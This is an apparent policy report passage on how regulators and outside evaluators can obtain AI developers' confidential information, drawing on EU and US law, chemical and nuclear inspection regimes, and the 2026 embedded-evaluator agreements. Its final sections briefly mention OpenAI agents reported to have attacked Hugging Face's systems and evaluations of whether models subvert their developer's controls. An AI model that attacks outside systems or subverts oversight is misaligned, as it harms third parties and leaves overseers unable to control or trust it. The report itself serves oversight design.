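Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already provides a model for settling such objections early. Researchers who want internal data from a very large platform apply to a national regulator, the digital services coordinator. They must show that they are independent of commercial interests, need the data to study systemic risks in the EU, and can keep it secure. If the coordinator agrees, it sends the platform a reasoned request. The platform then has 15 days to object that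 it lacks the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way to meet the request, and the coordinator has 15 days to decide. The coordinator can also require the researchers to work in a secure computing environment instead of downloading the data.

This procedure requires a platform that objects to explain what it could safely provide, so the objection doesn't end the discussion. It also has an official, rather than the person who wants the data, decide whether the request is justified. The AI Act gives outside researchers no comparable right. Under Article 91, the AI Office may, but need not, hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before sending a request, and the Commission both seeks the information and makes the initial decision on whether it is necessary.

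### Using and keeping the information

Article 75a allows the AI Office to use the information it collects under that article only for the purpose of the AI Act. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus adds that regulators may reuse information between the AI Act and the Digital Services Act only if the company agrees. Both rules leave room for reuse within the AI Act. Its purpose covers everything from systemic risks to the labelling of synthetic images, so the AI Office could use a file collected for one investigation in a very different one. Articles 91 and 92, which cover the most capable models, contain no purpose limit of their own.

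Article 78 partly fills this gap. It requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, secure the data they obtain, and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. *Article 78*, a commentary that includes the provision's text, notes that the provision has not changed since the Act's adoption. But the provision sets no fixed deadline for deletion, so an authority can say it still needs a file because the company might appeal or the authority might reopen the case. The Digital Omnibus also gives the AI Office five years to impose fines, which is a reason to keep evidence for a long time.

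The FRONTIER Act would reverse the storage rule by requiring both developers and verifiers to keep the unredacted assessment report and its supporting material for at least five years. Investigators could then find out what a verifier knew before an accident. But thieves could steal the same secrets from either firm, and the verifier might be much smaller than the developer and less able to defend itself.

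An overseer can preserve evidence without holding it. The developer keeps the file, and the overseer keeps only the file's hash and a note of its own conclusions. If a dispute arises three years later, the developer produces the file and a court checks that the hash still matches. Article 75a would support this arrangement, because it lets the AI Office order a company to retain data. But a developer facing a large fine might deliberately lose the file and accept the smaller penalty for doing so. The overseer may therefore have good reason to keep copies of the few documents that would decide a case.

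### Passing it on and publishing it

Information that a developer gives one European authority may reach several others. Under Article 74, market surveillance authorities report every year to the Commission and to competition regulators any information that might interest the competition regulators. The amended Article 77 lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, obtain documents through the market surveillance authority if they need them for their own work. Article 78 also permits exchanges of information with regulators outside the EU under agreements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. Each kind of sharing has a reasonable purpose. An equality regulator, for example, can hardly investigate a biased hiring tool without documents about it. But each additional recipient increases the risk that the information will be leaked or hacked.

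In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets unless the law authorises the disclosure. Offenders must be removed from their jobs and can be imprisoned for up to a year. The Act generally does not cover private auditors, so their duty of confidentiality would have to come from a contract or another statute. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that companies cannot sue directly under the Act, but they can ask a court to set aside an agency's unlawful decision to release their records.

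Journalists and competitors can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act. The act's fourth exemption lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that information counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The exemption only allows the agency to withhold this information, but the Trade Secrets Act usually requires it to.

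The FRONTIER Act would add an explicit exemption from the federal public-records law for the assessment reports and supporting material that the government receives about the very largest developers. The exemption does not mention the incident reports that developers would file under a different section of the bill, so those would depend on the general exemptions. The bill would, however, limit access to incident reports inside the federal department to staff with a specific need to know. The bill would also let state attorneys general sign up to receive reports, and their offices are subject to state public-records laws, which the exemption does not cover.

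When safety documents are meant for the public, the law can limit what the developer may redact. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. They may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. The rule does not require them to give the original to anyone. A reader who sees "two paragraphs on training methods, removed as a trade secret" cannot tell whether those paragraphs also described a failed test.

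The FRONTIER Act would let the government check redactions by requiring a developer that redacted a publication to send the complete version to an under secretary at the Department of Commerce. For the assessments of the very largest developers, federal or state attorneys general could challenge a redaction as too broad, and the under secretary would have 30 days to review it, reading the original in private if necessary. The drafting still needs work, because one clause gives the under secretary access to a redacted copy of the annual audit while another seems to require the developer to send the full text. The bill would also bar states from enforcing most of their own disclosure rules for catastrophic AI risks, which would probably displace the California rule.

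### Tax records and the limits of a remedy

The IRS's transfer of taxpayers' addresses to ICE, the US deportation agency, shows how a detailed set of legal limits can fail. Congress tightened the secrecy of tax records in the 1970s, after Watergate exposed abuses of them. The IRS may share certain information for criminal investigations if the requesting agency meets strict conditions, including supplying the taxpayer's address. The address requirement makes it harder for an agency to fish for information about people it has not properly identified.

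In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security agreed on a procedure for such requests. A federal judge declined to block the agreement the following month because, as written, it followed the statute. *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026) reports that in practice the IRS accepted a request if the address field contained any five- or nine-digit number, even if the number was not a real postal code. The software checked only the format of the field, and no official reviewed the requests one by one.

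The IRS started processing the requests in July 2025, and a second judge blocked the practice in November. An appeals court unanimously upheld the block on 8 September 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*). Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the missing addresses were the most egregious of several violations. The order is a preliminary injunction (Law360, *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing*), so it stops further transfers while the case continues.

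The injunction protected most of the people on ICE's list. Under the statute, taxpayers whose records had already been shared can claim at least $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure, which would come to about $43 million for the roughly 42,700 violations the lower court found. The government can avoid paying if it misread the law in good faith, and the public would pay any damages, not the officials who approved the transfers. Such penalties may do little to deter an agency whose leaders want the data shared.

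An AI developer would face the same problem with a regulator that automatically approved requests from other agencies. The developer might not even learn of the transfers. Requiring the overseer to log every disclosure and notify the developer beforehand would at least give the developer time to go to court.

### Why a legal promise can change

In 2025 officials changed how they applied the tax secrecy law, although Congress had not amended it. This is the easiest way for a promise of secrecy to lose its value. The government can also change its own policies without a vote. In March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to remove internal rules that kept them from sharing unclassified records with one another. A developer that had relied on such a rule when it handed over a file would have had no say in the rule's removal.

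Changing a statute takes longer, but the new version can apply to information that the government already holds. The pesticide maker Monsanto had given the US Environmental Protection Agency research on the safety of its products. From 1972 the law let companies mark parts of their submissions as trade secrets, which the agency then could not disclose. In 1978 Congress changed the law so that the agency could release much of this research, including studies it had received under the earlier promise of confidentiality. Monsanto sued, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) the Supreme Court did not stop the disclosures but held that the government might owe compensation for secrets submitted while the promise was in force. Research submitted before 1972 or after the 1978 change got no such protection, because the company had no explicit promise to rely on.

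Europe's rules leave similar room. Under the GDPR, a new law can let an authority reuse personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one, if the law is a necessary and proportionate way to protect an important public interest. The AI Act was less than two years old when the Digital Omnibus changed who may inspect AI systems and who may obtain documents from whom. Those amendments added several safeguards for developers, which legislators could remove through the same procedure.

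To guard against a later change in the rules, a developer can ask for compensation for any new use of its information, or for a fixed date by which the information must be deleted. Deletion is more dependable, because a later government cannot share a file that no longer exists. But it has to happen before the rules change, and the developer needs some way to know that no copy survived in a backup. If the overseer makes a narrow request at the start, neither problem arises for the information it never collects.

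### A data request, narrowed clause by clause

Suppose a developer's safety policy promises that staff will review every conversation flagged by its biological-weapons filter within 24 hours. The developer relies on this policy to meet its duty under the AI Act to reduce systemic risks. The AI Office wants to know whether staff kept the promise from September to November 2026, and an official drafts this request:

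> Under our powers to supervise AI, please send us all records of how your service handles requests about biological weapons, including user conversations, the filter's source code and staff messages. We will keep the records for as long as we need them and may share them with other authorities. Please reply as soon as possible.

The request doesn't specify what the official is trying to find out, so nobody can judge whether the records are necessary. Once the request states the claim being checked, most of the records listed are unnecessary. The time between a flag and its review doesn't depend on what the user wrote, so the official doesn't need the conversations. The source code would show how the filter decides what to flag, not how long reviews take. Staff messages might explain why a review was late, but the official doesn't yet know whether any were.

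That leaves a table with one row for each flagged conversation, 12,000 in this example. A random case number and the delay in minutes between the flag and the review are enough to check the promise. The table can leave out the user's account, which is unnecessary, and the exact times of the flag and the review, because someone who knows when a person was using the service might use them to pick out that person's row.

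The developer could invent the delays, so the request also needs a way to check the table. After receiving it, the official picks 200 rows at random and compares them with the original log at the developer's office. The text of the conversations is hidden. If 2% of the rows were false, the chance that all 200 would match is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2%. The official sees the exact times for these 200 cases but takes no copy.

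The last two sentences of the draft give the AI Office more freedom than it needs. It can promise to use the table only for this check and to delete it after any appeal, while the developer keeps the original. It cannot promise that no later law will require disclosure, but it can promise a warning. A deadline and a procedure for objections, borrowed from the Digital Services Act, complete the request:

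> Under Article 91 of the AI Act, we are checking whether, from 1 September to 30 November 2026, your staff reviewed every conversation flagged by your biological-weapons filter within 24 hours. Send one row for each flagged conversation, with a random case number and the delay before review in minutes. Do not send the conversations themselves, account details or exact times. We will choose 200 rows and compare them with your log at your office. You may cover all other information, and we will take no copies. We will use the table only for this check. If the law requires us to disclose it to anyone else, we will tell you at least 15 days beforehand unless a court forbids it. We will delete the table 30 days after the case and any appeal end, and keep only its hash and our finding. You will keep the table for five years. Reply within 30 days. Within the first 15 you may object and propose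 other evidence, and an official outside the investigation will decide on your objection. Article 101 provides for fines if you supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

If 40 rows show a delay of more than 24 hours, the official can send a second request about those 40 cases, and this time the staff messages may be necessary. However, a developer could meet its deadline by making the filter less sensitive, so that it flagged fewer conversations. The narrow request would not reveal this, because every row in the table would still be true. A sharp fall in the number of rows from one month to the next might be a hint, but the table has no dates. Adding the month to each row would let the official see such a fall and would reveal very little about any user.

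## Letting inspectors on site without showing them everything

The official who compares 200 rows with the developer's log has to visit the developer's office. A written request limits what the developer sends out, but an official walking through the office may also see training results on a whiteboard or overhear engineers discussing an unreleased model.

Chemical-weapons inspectors have dealt with this problem since the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have commercial uses, so inspectors must visit factories whose owners want to keep their processes secret. The treaty relies on managed access, which lets a host shield unrelated secrets as long as the inspectors can still answer the question they came to investigate.

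The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). They routinely visit factories that governments have declared. A member country that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection of any site at short notice. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the procedure, and the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* limits what inspectors may do with what they learn. By 2021 no country had demanded a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well the procedure would work against a host with something to hide. But factories use many of the same protective measures during routine inspections.

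### From the notice to the factory gate

The OPCW sends every member country the names, nationalities and qualifications of its proposed inspectors. Under the Verification Annex, a country can reject any of them within 30 days without giving a reason. It can also object to an inspector later, but not to anyone on a team whose visit the OPCW has already announced. This stops a host from delaying an inspection by rejecting the team when it arrives. A challenge inspection team can't include citizens of the accusing country or the accused one. The accuser may send an observer, but the host decides what the observer can see on site.

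The accuser has to name the site, the treaty provisions at issue and the reasons for its suspicion. The OPCW's Director-General then gives the inspectors a mandate, which they may not exceed. They have to start with the least intrusive methods they consider acceptable, and may not seek or record information clearly unrelated to the suspected violation.

| When | What happens in a challenge inspection |
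|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country | The OPCW tells the host which site the team will inspect |
| Within 12 hours of arrival | The host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| Within 24 hours of arrival | The host accepts the requested boundary or proposes a wider one |
| Within 36 hours of arrival | The host brings the team to the boundary |
| Within 108 hours of arrival | The host lets the team inside |
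| For up to 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more | The team inspects the site |
| Within 20 days of the end | The host receives a draft of the final report |

A host can therefore have five days between learning the location and letting inspectors inside. It would struggle to dismantle a chemical plant in that time without anyone noticing. Once inspectors reach the boundary, they can watch the exits, take air and soil samples, and search departing vehicles other than personal cars. They may not search people who leave.

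Site staff brief the inspectors on the layout, the work done there and the records available, which can take up to three hours in a routine inspection. The host can use the briefing to point out equipment, documents or areas it considers sensitive and irrelevant to the inspection. The inspectors then write a plan listing the places they want to see, and negotiate with the host over how much access they will get to each.

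### What the host may cover up

The host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and turn off displays. In exceptional cases, it can let only one inspector into part of the site. The host's staff take the photographs and usually the samples, at the inspectors' request, and the inspectors may not operate the plant themselves. They can interview employees only with the host's representatives present, which probably makes some employees less candid.

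A host that withholds access must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern another way. Suppose a company has covered a reactor because its shape would reveal a new process. It could lift one corner of the cover, or let an inspector look at the reactor from the doorway. The inspectors can't force the host to lift the cover. But their report has to describe how much access they got and whether it was enough to fulfil the mandate, so the accuser will learn if the host was unhelpful.

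Limiting sample analysis can protect secrets without keeping inspectors out of a room. A full analysis might reveal a company's ingredients, so the host may limit it to checking whether the sample contains chemicals on the treaty's lists or the substances they break down into. The inspectors then learn nothing about the other ingredients. However, an analysis limited this way could miss a banned weapon. The treaty bans any toxic chemical made as a weapon, but its lists did not name the Novichok nerve agents until 2020, two years after one of them poisoned several people in Salisbury, England.

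The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, helps American companies by leading a team of officials that accompanies the inspectors. BIS's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* recommends planning a route that avoids sensitive areas. It also says a company might "hide in place", leaving a sensitive machine where it is, uncovered, because covering it would draw the inspectors' attention. A company has to identify its own secrets, because the officials won't give special handling to anything it doesn't point out. If the company refuses to admit the inspectors, the officials seek a warrant.

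These officials also learn the company's secrets. According to BIS's *Confidential Business Information*, the US government must give such information to other federal agencies that need it to enforce the treaty legislation "or any other law". A congressional committee with jurisdiction can also obtain it. Covering a machine does little to hide it from the company's own government if government officials helped choose the cover. An AI developer would need limits on its government escorts as well as on its inspectors.

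### Choosing rooms at random

The host can also offer to open a fixed number of rooms, as long as the inspectors choose which ones. Suppose a site has 100 rooms, 5 of them hide something forbidden, and the inspectors pick 20 at random. The chance that they miss the first hidden room is 80/100. If they do, their 20 picks all lie among the other 99 rooms, so the chance that they also miss the second is 79/99. Continuing in this way, the chance that they miss all five is:

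(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96) ≈ 0.32

The inspectors therefore have about a 68% chance of opening at least one room where something is hidden, while 80 rooms stay closed. To reach 95%, they would have to open 45 rooms. If something were hidden in only one room, opening 20 rooms would give them only a 20% chance of finding it.

A second visit with 20 new random picks would raise the chance of finding at least one of the five rooms to about 90%, if the host hadn't moved anything. By then the inspectors would have seen about 36 different rooms, so repeated sampling also reveals more of the site. The calculation holds only if the host can't empty a room after the inspectors choose it and the inspectors recognise what they find.

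*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors visit only the largest data centres and examine randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone has tampered with remote monitoring equipment. If a developer had tampered with 1% of the chips, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one, whether the site held 10,000 chips or 100,000. The same checks would almost certainly miss a single altered chip, but a developer can't train a leading model on one chip.

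### Reports, secrets and leaks

The inspectors' report may contain only facts relevant to the treaty. Before the OPCW circulates the final report on a challenge inspection, the host can identify confidential details that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The OPCW removes them where possible, but it makes the final decision.

The OPCW's *Policy on Confidentiality* (2017) sorts confidential information into three levels: restricted, protected and highly protected. Inspection reports might be protected, and customer lists or process diagrams highly protected. The host can keep the most sensitive documents locked up at the factory, where inspectors read them during the visit. If inspectors accidentally see a secret that is irrelevant to the treaty, they will still remember it, but they must not record it or pass it on, and must treat it as highly protected.

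OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and the Confidentiality Annex also forbids them to disclose what they learned, with no time limit. The Director-General must investigate if there is good reason to suspect a breach or a member country alleges one. Current staff face disciplinary action, and in serious cases the Director-General can waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. Former staff can lose financial benefits and any chance of working for the OPCW again. But the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a company whose process ends up with a competitor can't claim damages from it.

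The OPCW has used these procedures. In 2019 a document on its investigation of an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria, appeared on the website of a group that studies propaganda about the war. The OPCW (2020) investigated and found that two former officials had failed to protect confidential information. The two men declined to take part in the inquiry. Their supporters called them whistle-blowers, but the OPCW's Director-General rejected that description and said they "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence", according to the Daily Herald.

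This leak was easy to detect because somebody published the document. If an inspector had quietly described a company's process to a competitor, the OPCW might never have found out. The dispute was also about the OPCW's own findings, not a factory's trade secrets. Confidentiality rules that protect a host also restrict an inspector who thinks the official conclusion is wrong. Routine inspectors can attach a dissenting view to their report, but the report is confidential. Evaluators who work inside AI developers face a similar conflict between secrecy and publication.

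### Nuclear and missile inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, described how the agency protected confidential information. Countries had to approve their inspectors, could have them escorted, and could require them to examine sensitive information on the country's premises. Greco reported few cases of misconduct, none very significant. He was more worried that the agency kept so much secret that outsiders couldn't judge whether its inspections worked.

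The right to reject inspectors can also weaken an inspection, even if no equipment is covered. In 2023 Iran excluded several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, about a third of the core group there by the agency's count, which made the agency's work harder.

After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access to more places in countries that accept it. A host can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, to keep a site safe, or to prevent the spread of information that could help someone build a bomb. As in the chemical treaty, the host may limit how inspectors check the site, but they must still be able to obtain credible assurance that it contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

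In missile treaties, an object's size often determined whether the host could hide it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to eliminate their medium-range ground-launched missiles. If one side covered an object during an inspection, it had to show that the object wasn't a banned missile, for example by partly uncovering, measuring or weighing it. Greco notes that only the host could operate the measuring devices, and that its escorts could inspect the visitors' equipment on arrival. A 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe let escorts refuse to open any container less than two metres wide, high or long, because the weapons the treaty limited wouldn't fit inside.

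New START, a later treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers concealed their design. They could also use agreed radiation detectors to confirm that an object the host called non-nuclear was non-nuclear. Detailed radiation readings from a warhead could reveal its design, so measuring one would require an information barrier, which displays only an agreed result. Inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The covers and counting rules protected secrets well, but they could not verify anything once one side refused to let inspectors in.

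A fixed quota also limits how much an overseer can learn over a year and how often it can disrupt a host's work. For most ordinary chemical plants, the Chemical Weapons Convention sets an annual limit per country of three inspections plus 5% of the declared sites, with a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites can expect at most eight inspections a year. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) cites the OPCW's plan for 2000. The plan included six inspections among roughly 5,500 plants in the lowest-risk group, so a cheating plant in that group had about a one in a thousand chance of a visit that year.

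### Spying through the inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. Governments supplied its professional staff, as a former official explained in an interview published by the UN. They also supplied much of its equipment, and the United States used some of it to spy.

In 1996, American technicians installed a system to transmit pictures to Baghdad from UNSCOM's cameras in Iraqi weapons facilities. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarises a 1999 Washington Post investigation, which found that the technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. The newspaper relied on unnamed US officials, who said that UNSCOM did not know. The White House would not comment on that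 claim. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* quotes a spokesman as saying that everything the United States did was meant to support the inspections.

The US government did confirm a separate operation in which, at UNSCOM's request, it had installed equipment to intercept coded radio messages from the Iraqi security services, which were hiding weapons and also protecting Saddam Hussein. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the Americans passed on the parts about weapons and kept the rest. Press reports said the United States then used some of this information to choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998. The inspectors had a legitimate reason to ask for help, but they gave a foreign government access to far more information than they needed.

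Saddam Hussein's fear that inspections would expose his security services was therefore at least partly justified. This doesn't show that spying ended the inspections, because Iraq had banned them in August 1998, months before these reports appeared, and also had weapons programmes to conceal. But the scandal gave UNSCOM's opponents a strong argument, and a UN panel recommended in March 1999 that the inspectors be UN employees wherever possible.

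The Security Council replaced UNSCOM later that year with a new commission whose staff the UN employed directly. Its head, Hans Blix, recruited from 44 countries, about three times as many as before, and threatened to dismiss any spies immediately. The Mail & Guardian reported that only 27 of his 270 staff were American. These changes reduced one government's influence over the inspectors, but a UN employee can still spy for a government or unknowingly carry equipment built for spying. The chemical and missile treaties let the host examine inspectors' equipment, but this addresses the second problem only if the host can recognise a hidden component. The same problem would arise with any monitoring box that AI inspectors plugged into a developer's network.

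### Why talks on biological weapons collapsed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspections. Its members spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have required countries to declare relevant facilities and accept visits. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed. Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, cite an official close to the negotiations who said no other country there had opposed the draft.

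The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives the American objections. Ambassador Donald Mahley argued that visits could expose trade secrets, because even the size and layout of a production line can reveal a company's market and methods. Covering the line might make a harmless factory look guilty, and the company might then have to reveal the secret to clear its name. He also objected that visits could expose American research on biological defense, and that some countries wanted to use the talks to weaken export controls.

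His most basic objection was that the visits would rarely catch anyone. Chemical-weapons ingredients are toxic and corrosive, so a plant that makes them needs recognisable equipment. Almost any sizeable biological facility, by contrast, could be diverted to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of potentially relevant sites. He said even the most intrusive visits physically possible would not produce reliable information. If he was right, better protection for trade secrets could not have saved the protocol, because the visits would still have had almost no benefit.

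Pearson and colleagues replied that the visits were supposed to build confidence in what countries declared, and that a cheat could never be sure of escaping them. They also wrote that critics of the Chemical Weapons Convention had predicted the same harm to innocent companies, and that it hadn't happened. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because that treaty was only four years old at the time and a company may not know that someone has copied its process. But Mahley didn't cite a case of an inspector stealing a trade secret. The two sides disagreed both about how much the visits could reveal to an inspector and about how much they might reveal to a competitor. Better covers and secrecy agreements could have addressed only the second disagreement.

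### What carries over to an AI company

Like a chemical plant, a large data centre is hard to disguise, because it needs a great deal of electricity and cooling. But as with equipment in a biological laboratory, an inspector can't tell by looking at a rack of chips whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. To judge the software, the inspector needs records from the machines or a test of the model.

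Site visits are therefore most useful for claims about hardware. Inspectors can count chips, look for hidden rooms and check that nobody has broken the seal on a monitoring device. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspections as usable now, although they take a lot of labour and leave gaps between visits. Baker and colleagues suggest that data centres' existing security cameras could help to show whether anyone moved or tampered with chips. They also warn that inspectors would struggle to find a data centre that was underwater or otherwise well hidden, a problem that more access to declared sites would not solve.

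*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends building AI data centres away from military installations and from data centres that do other work. Inspectors could then examine the AI site closely without being exposed to other secrets.

Most of the rules for inspectors would need little change. A developer could reject people with ties to its competitors before any inspection begins, but not once it knows who is coming. A written mandate could limit the team to checking one claim, and inspectors could record every refusal of access in their report. Most importantly, a developer that refuses access would have to offer another way to settle the question. If it won't show its training code, for example, it might let inspectors compare its electricity records with the computation it declared.

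Logging off the computers would be harder to justify at an AI company, where the evidence is on those computers, than at a chemical plant, where it is mostly in the tanks and pipes. The developer would instead have to leave some records visible and hide others, possibly within the same file, as it did with the conversations in the flagged-request log.

The chemical treaty's timetable would also be far too slow, because a host could have five days to remove a model before letting inspectors in. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A network connection of 100 gigabits per second could copy it to another site in less than three minutes, and the developer could then delete the original. Watching the gates wouldn't prevent this, because the copy could leave by cable or in the pocket of an employee whom the inspectors aren't allowed to search.

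Short notice alone can't fix this, because inspectors need more than three minutes to get through reception. The developer would have to create the evidence before it knew an inspection was coming. For example, if it published a cryptographic commitment to its logs and model files every day, inspectors could later detect a missing or altered file, but they couldn't detect a model that the developer had never recorded. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes keeping a model's weights in a small number of monitored locations, with enough security to stop the developer's own staff from moving them elsewhere.

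Copying by inspectors is just as dangerous. An inspector who leaves with a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it, whereas one who memorises the layout of a chemical plant still has to build a plant to profit from it. A developer would therefore have good reason to ban phones, laptops and storage drives from the inspection, and to supply any computer the inspectors use. The inspectors would then need some way to check that the developer's computer was showing them accurate information.

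## Giving outside evaluators inside access and settling what they may publish

Inspectors who visit for a few days have to rely on what the developer's computers show them. In autumn 2026 leading AI companies began trying embedded evaluators, a few outsiders who work inside the company for weeks or months with access close to an employee's. They can look for records themselves and question the people who made them. Embedded evaluators also learn far more than any single check requires, so the developer protects its secrets mainly by choosing whom to admit and controlling what they publish.

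Evaluators wanted to work this way because tests of a finished model can miss dangers that arise earlier. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and that many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo argues that no test of a final version could have caught the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

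### From the September pledges to the first agreements

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". In a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), he said the team would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. He compared the evaluators to bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside a bank's employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

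Neither pledge settled the terms. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published their demands in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted companies to admit several evaluation organisations that no developer owns and whose pay does not depend on their findings. They also wanted evaluators to have the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders. Under their terms, the company could not retaliate against an unflattering report by suing or cutting off funds.

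The letter would let evaluators publish their findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process. A company could remove material only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. These grounds are reasonable, but the letter doesn't say who decides whether an interest is critical.

In the same month, companies including Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include working with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose their auditors before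 those standards exist.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from the nonprofit evaluator METR. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with other organisations. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors.

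### The terms of access

Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR could publish its conclusions without a veto from the company. But even without a veto, a developer may still be able to remove the evidence for a conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that review.

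OpenAI's agreement with Apollo is narrower and more specific about redactions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project with "scoped rules of access".

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months |
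| Scope | Safety commitments, incidents, models and training, according to the pledge | Four claims about whether models subvert their developer's controls |
| Access | Internal tools, company equipment and a workspace | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, with tools and computing power |
| What the company may redact | Any non-public information, in METR's November review | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
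| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether the company made any, and whether findings depended significantly on the missing material | How they affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

OpenAI has different agreements with METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work.

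In both columns of the table, the company chose who would check it. Gyges argues that METR therefore can't act as a bank supervisor does, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to step aside, though these ties don't show that METR has softened a finding.

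Evaluators have different policies on payment from developers. METR accepts no payment from OpenAI or other developers for this kind of independent assessment, though it accepts free use of their models. Apollo Research says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally charges a market rate, refuses fees that depend on the result, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. Working unpaid removes the risk of losing a fee, but any evaluator can still lose its access.

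### A quarrel over scope

The agreement with Apollo soon led to a dispute over access. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Mark Chen called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access OpenAI intended to give. Chen also said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence the decision while talks continued. Nightingale, a nonprofit safety group, judged that the access offered was not enough to assess the agreed claims.

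The four claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the company could detect the reasoning behind it. They help show why scope matters. Records from one part of one model's training might refute the claim about training, but checking the claim about internal use would require separate records of what models did while OpenAI's staff were using them.

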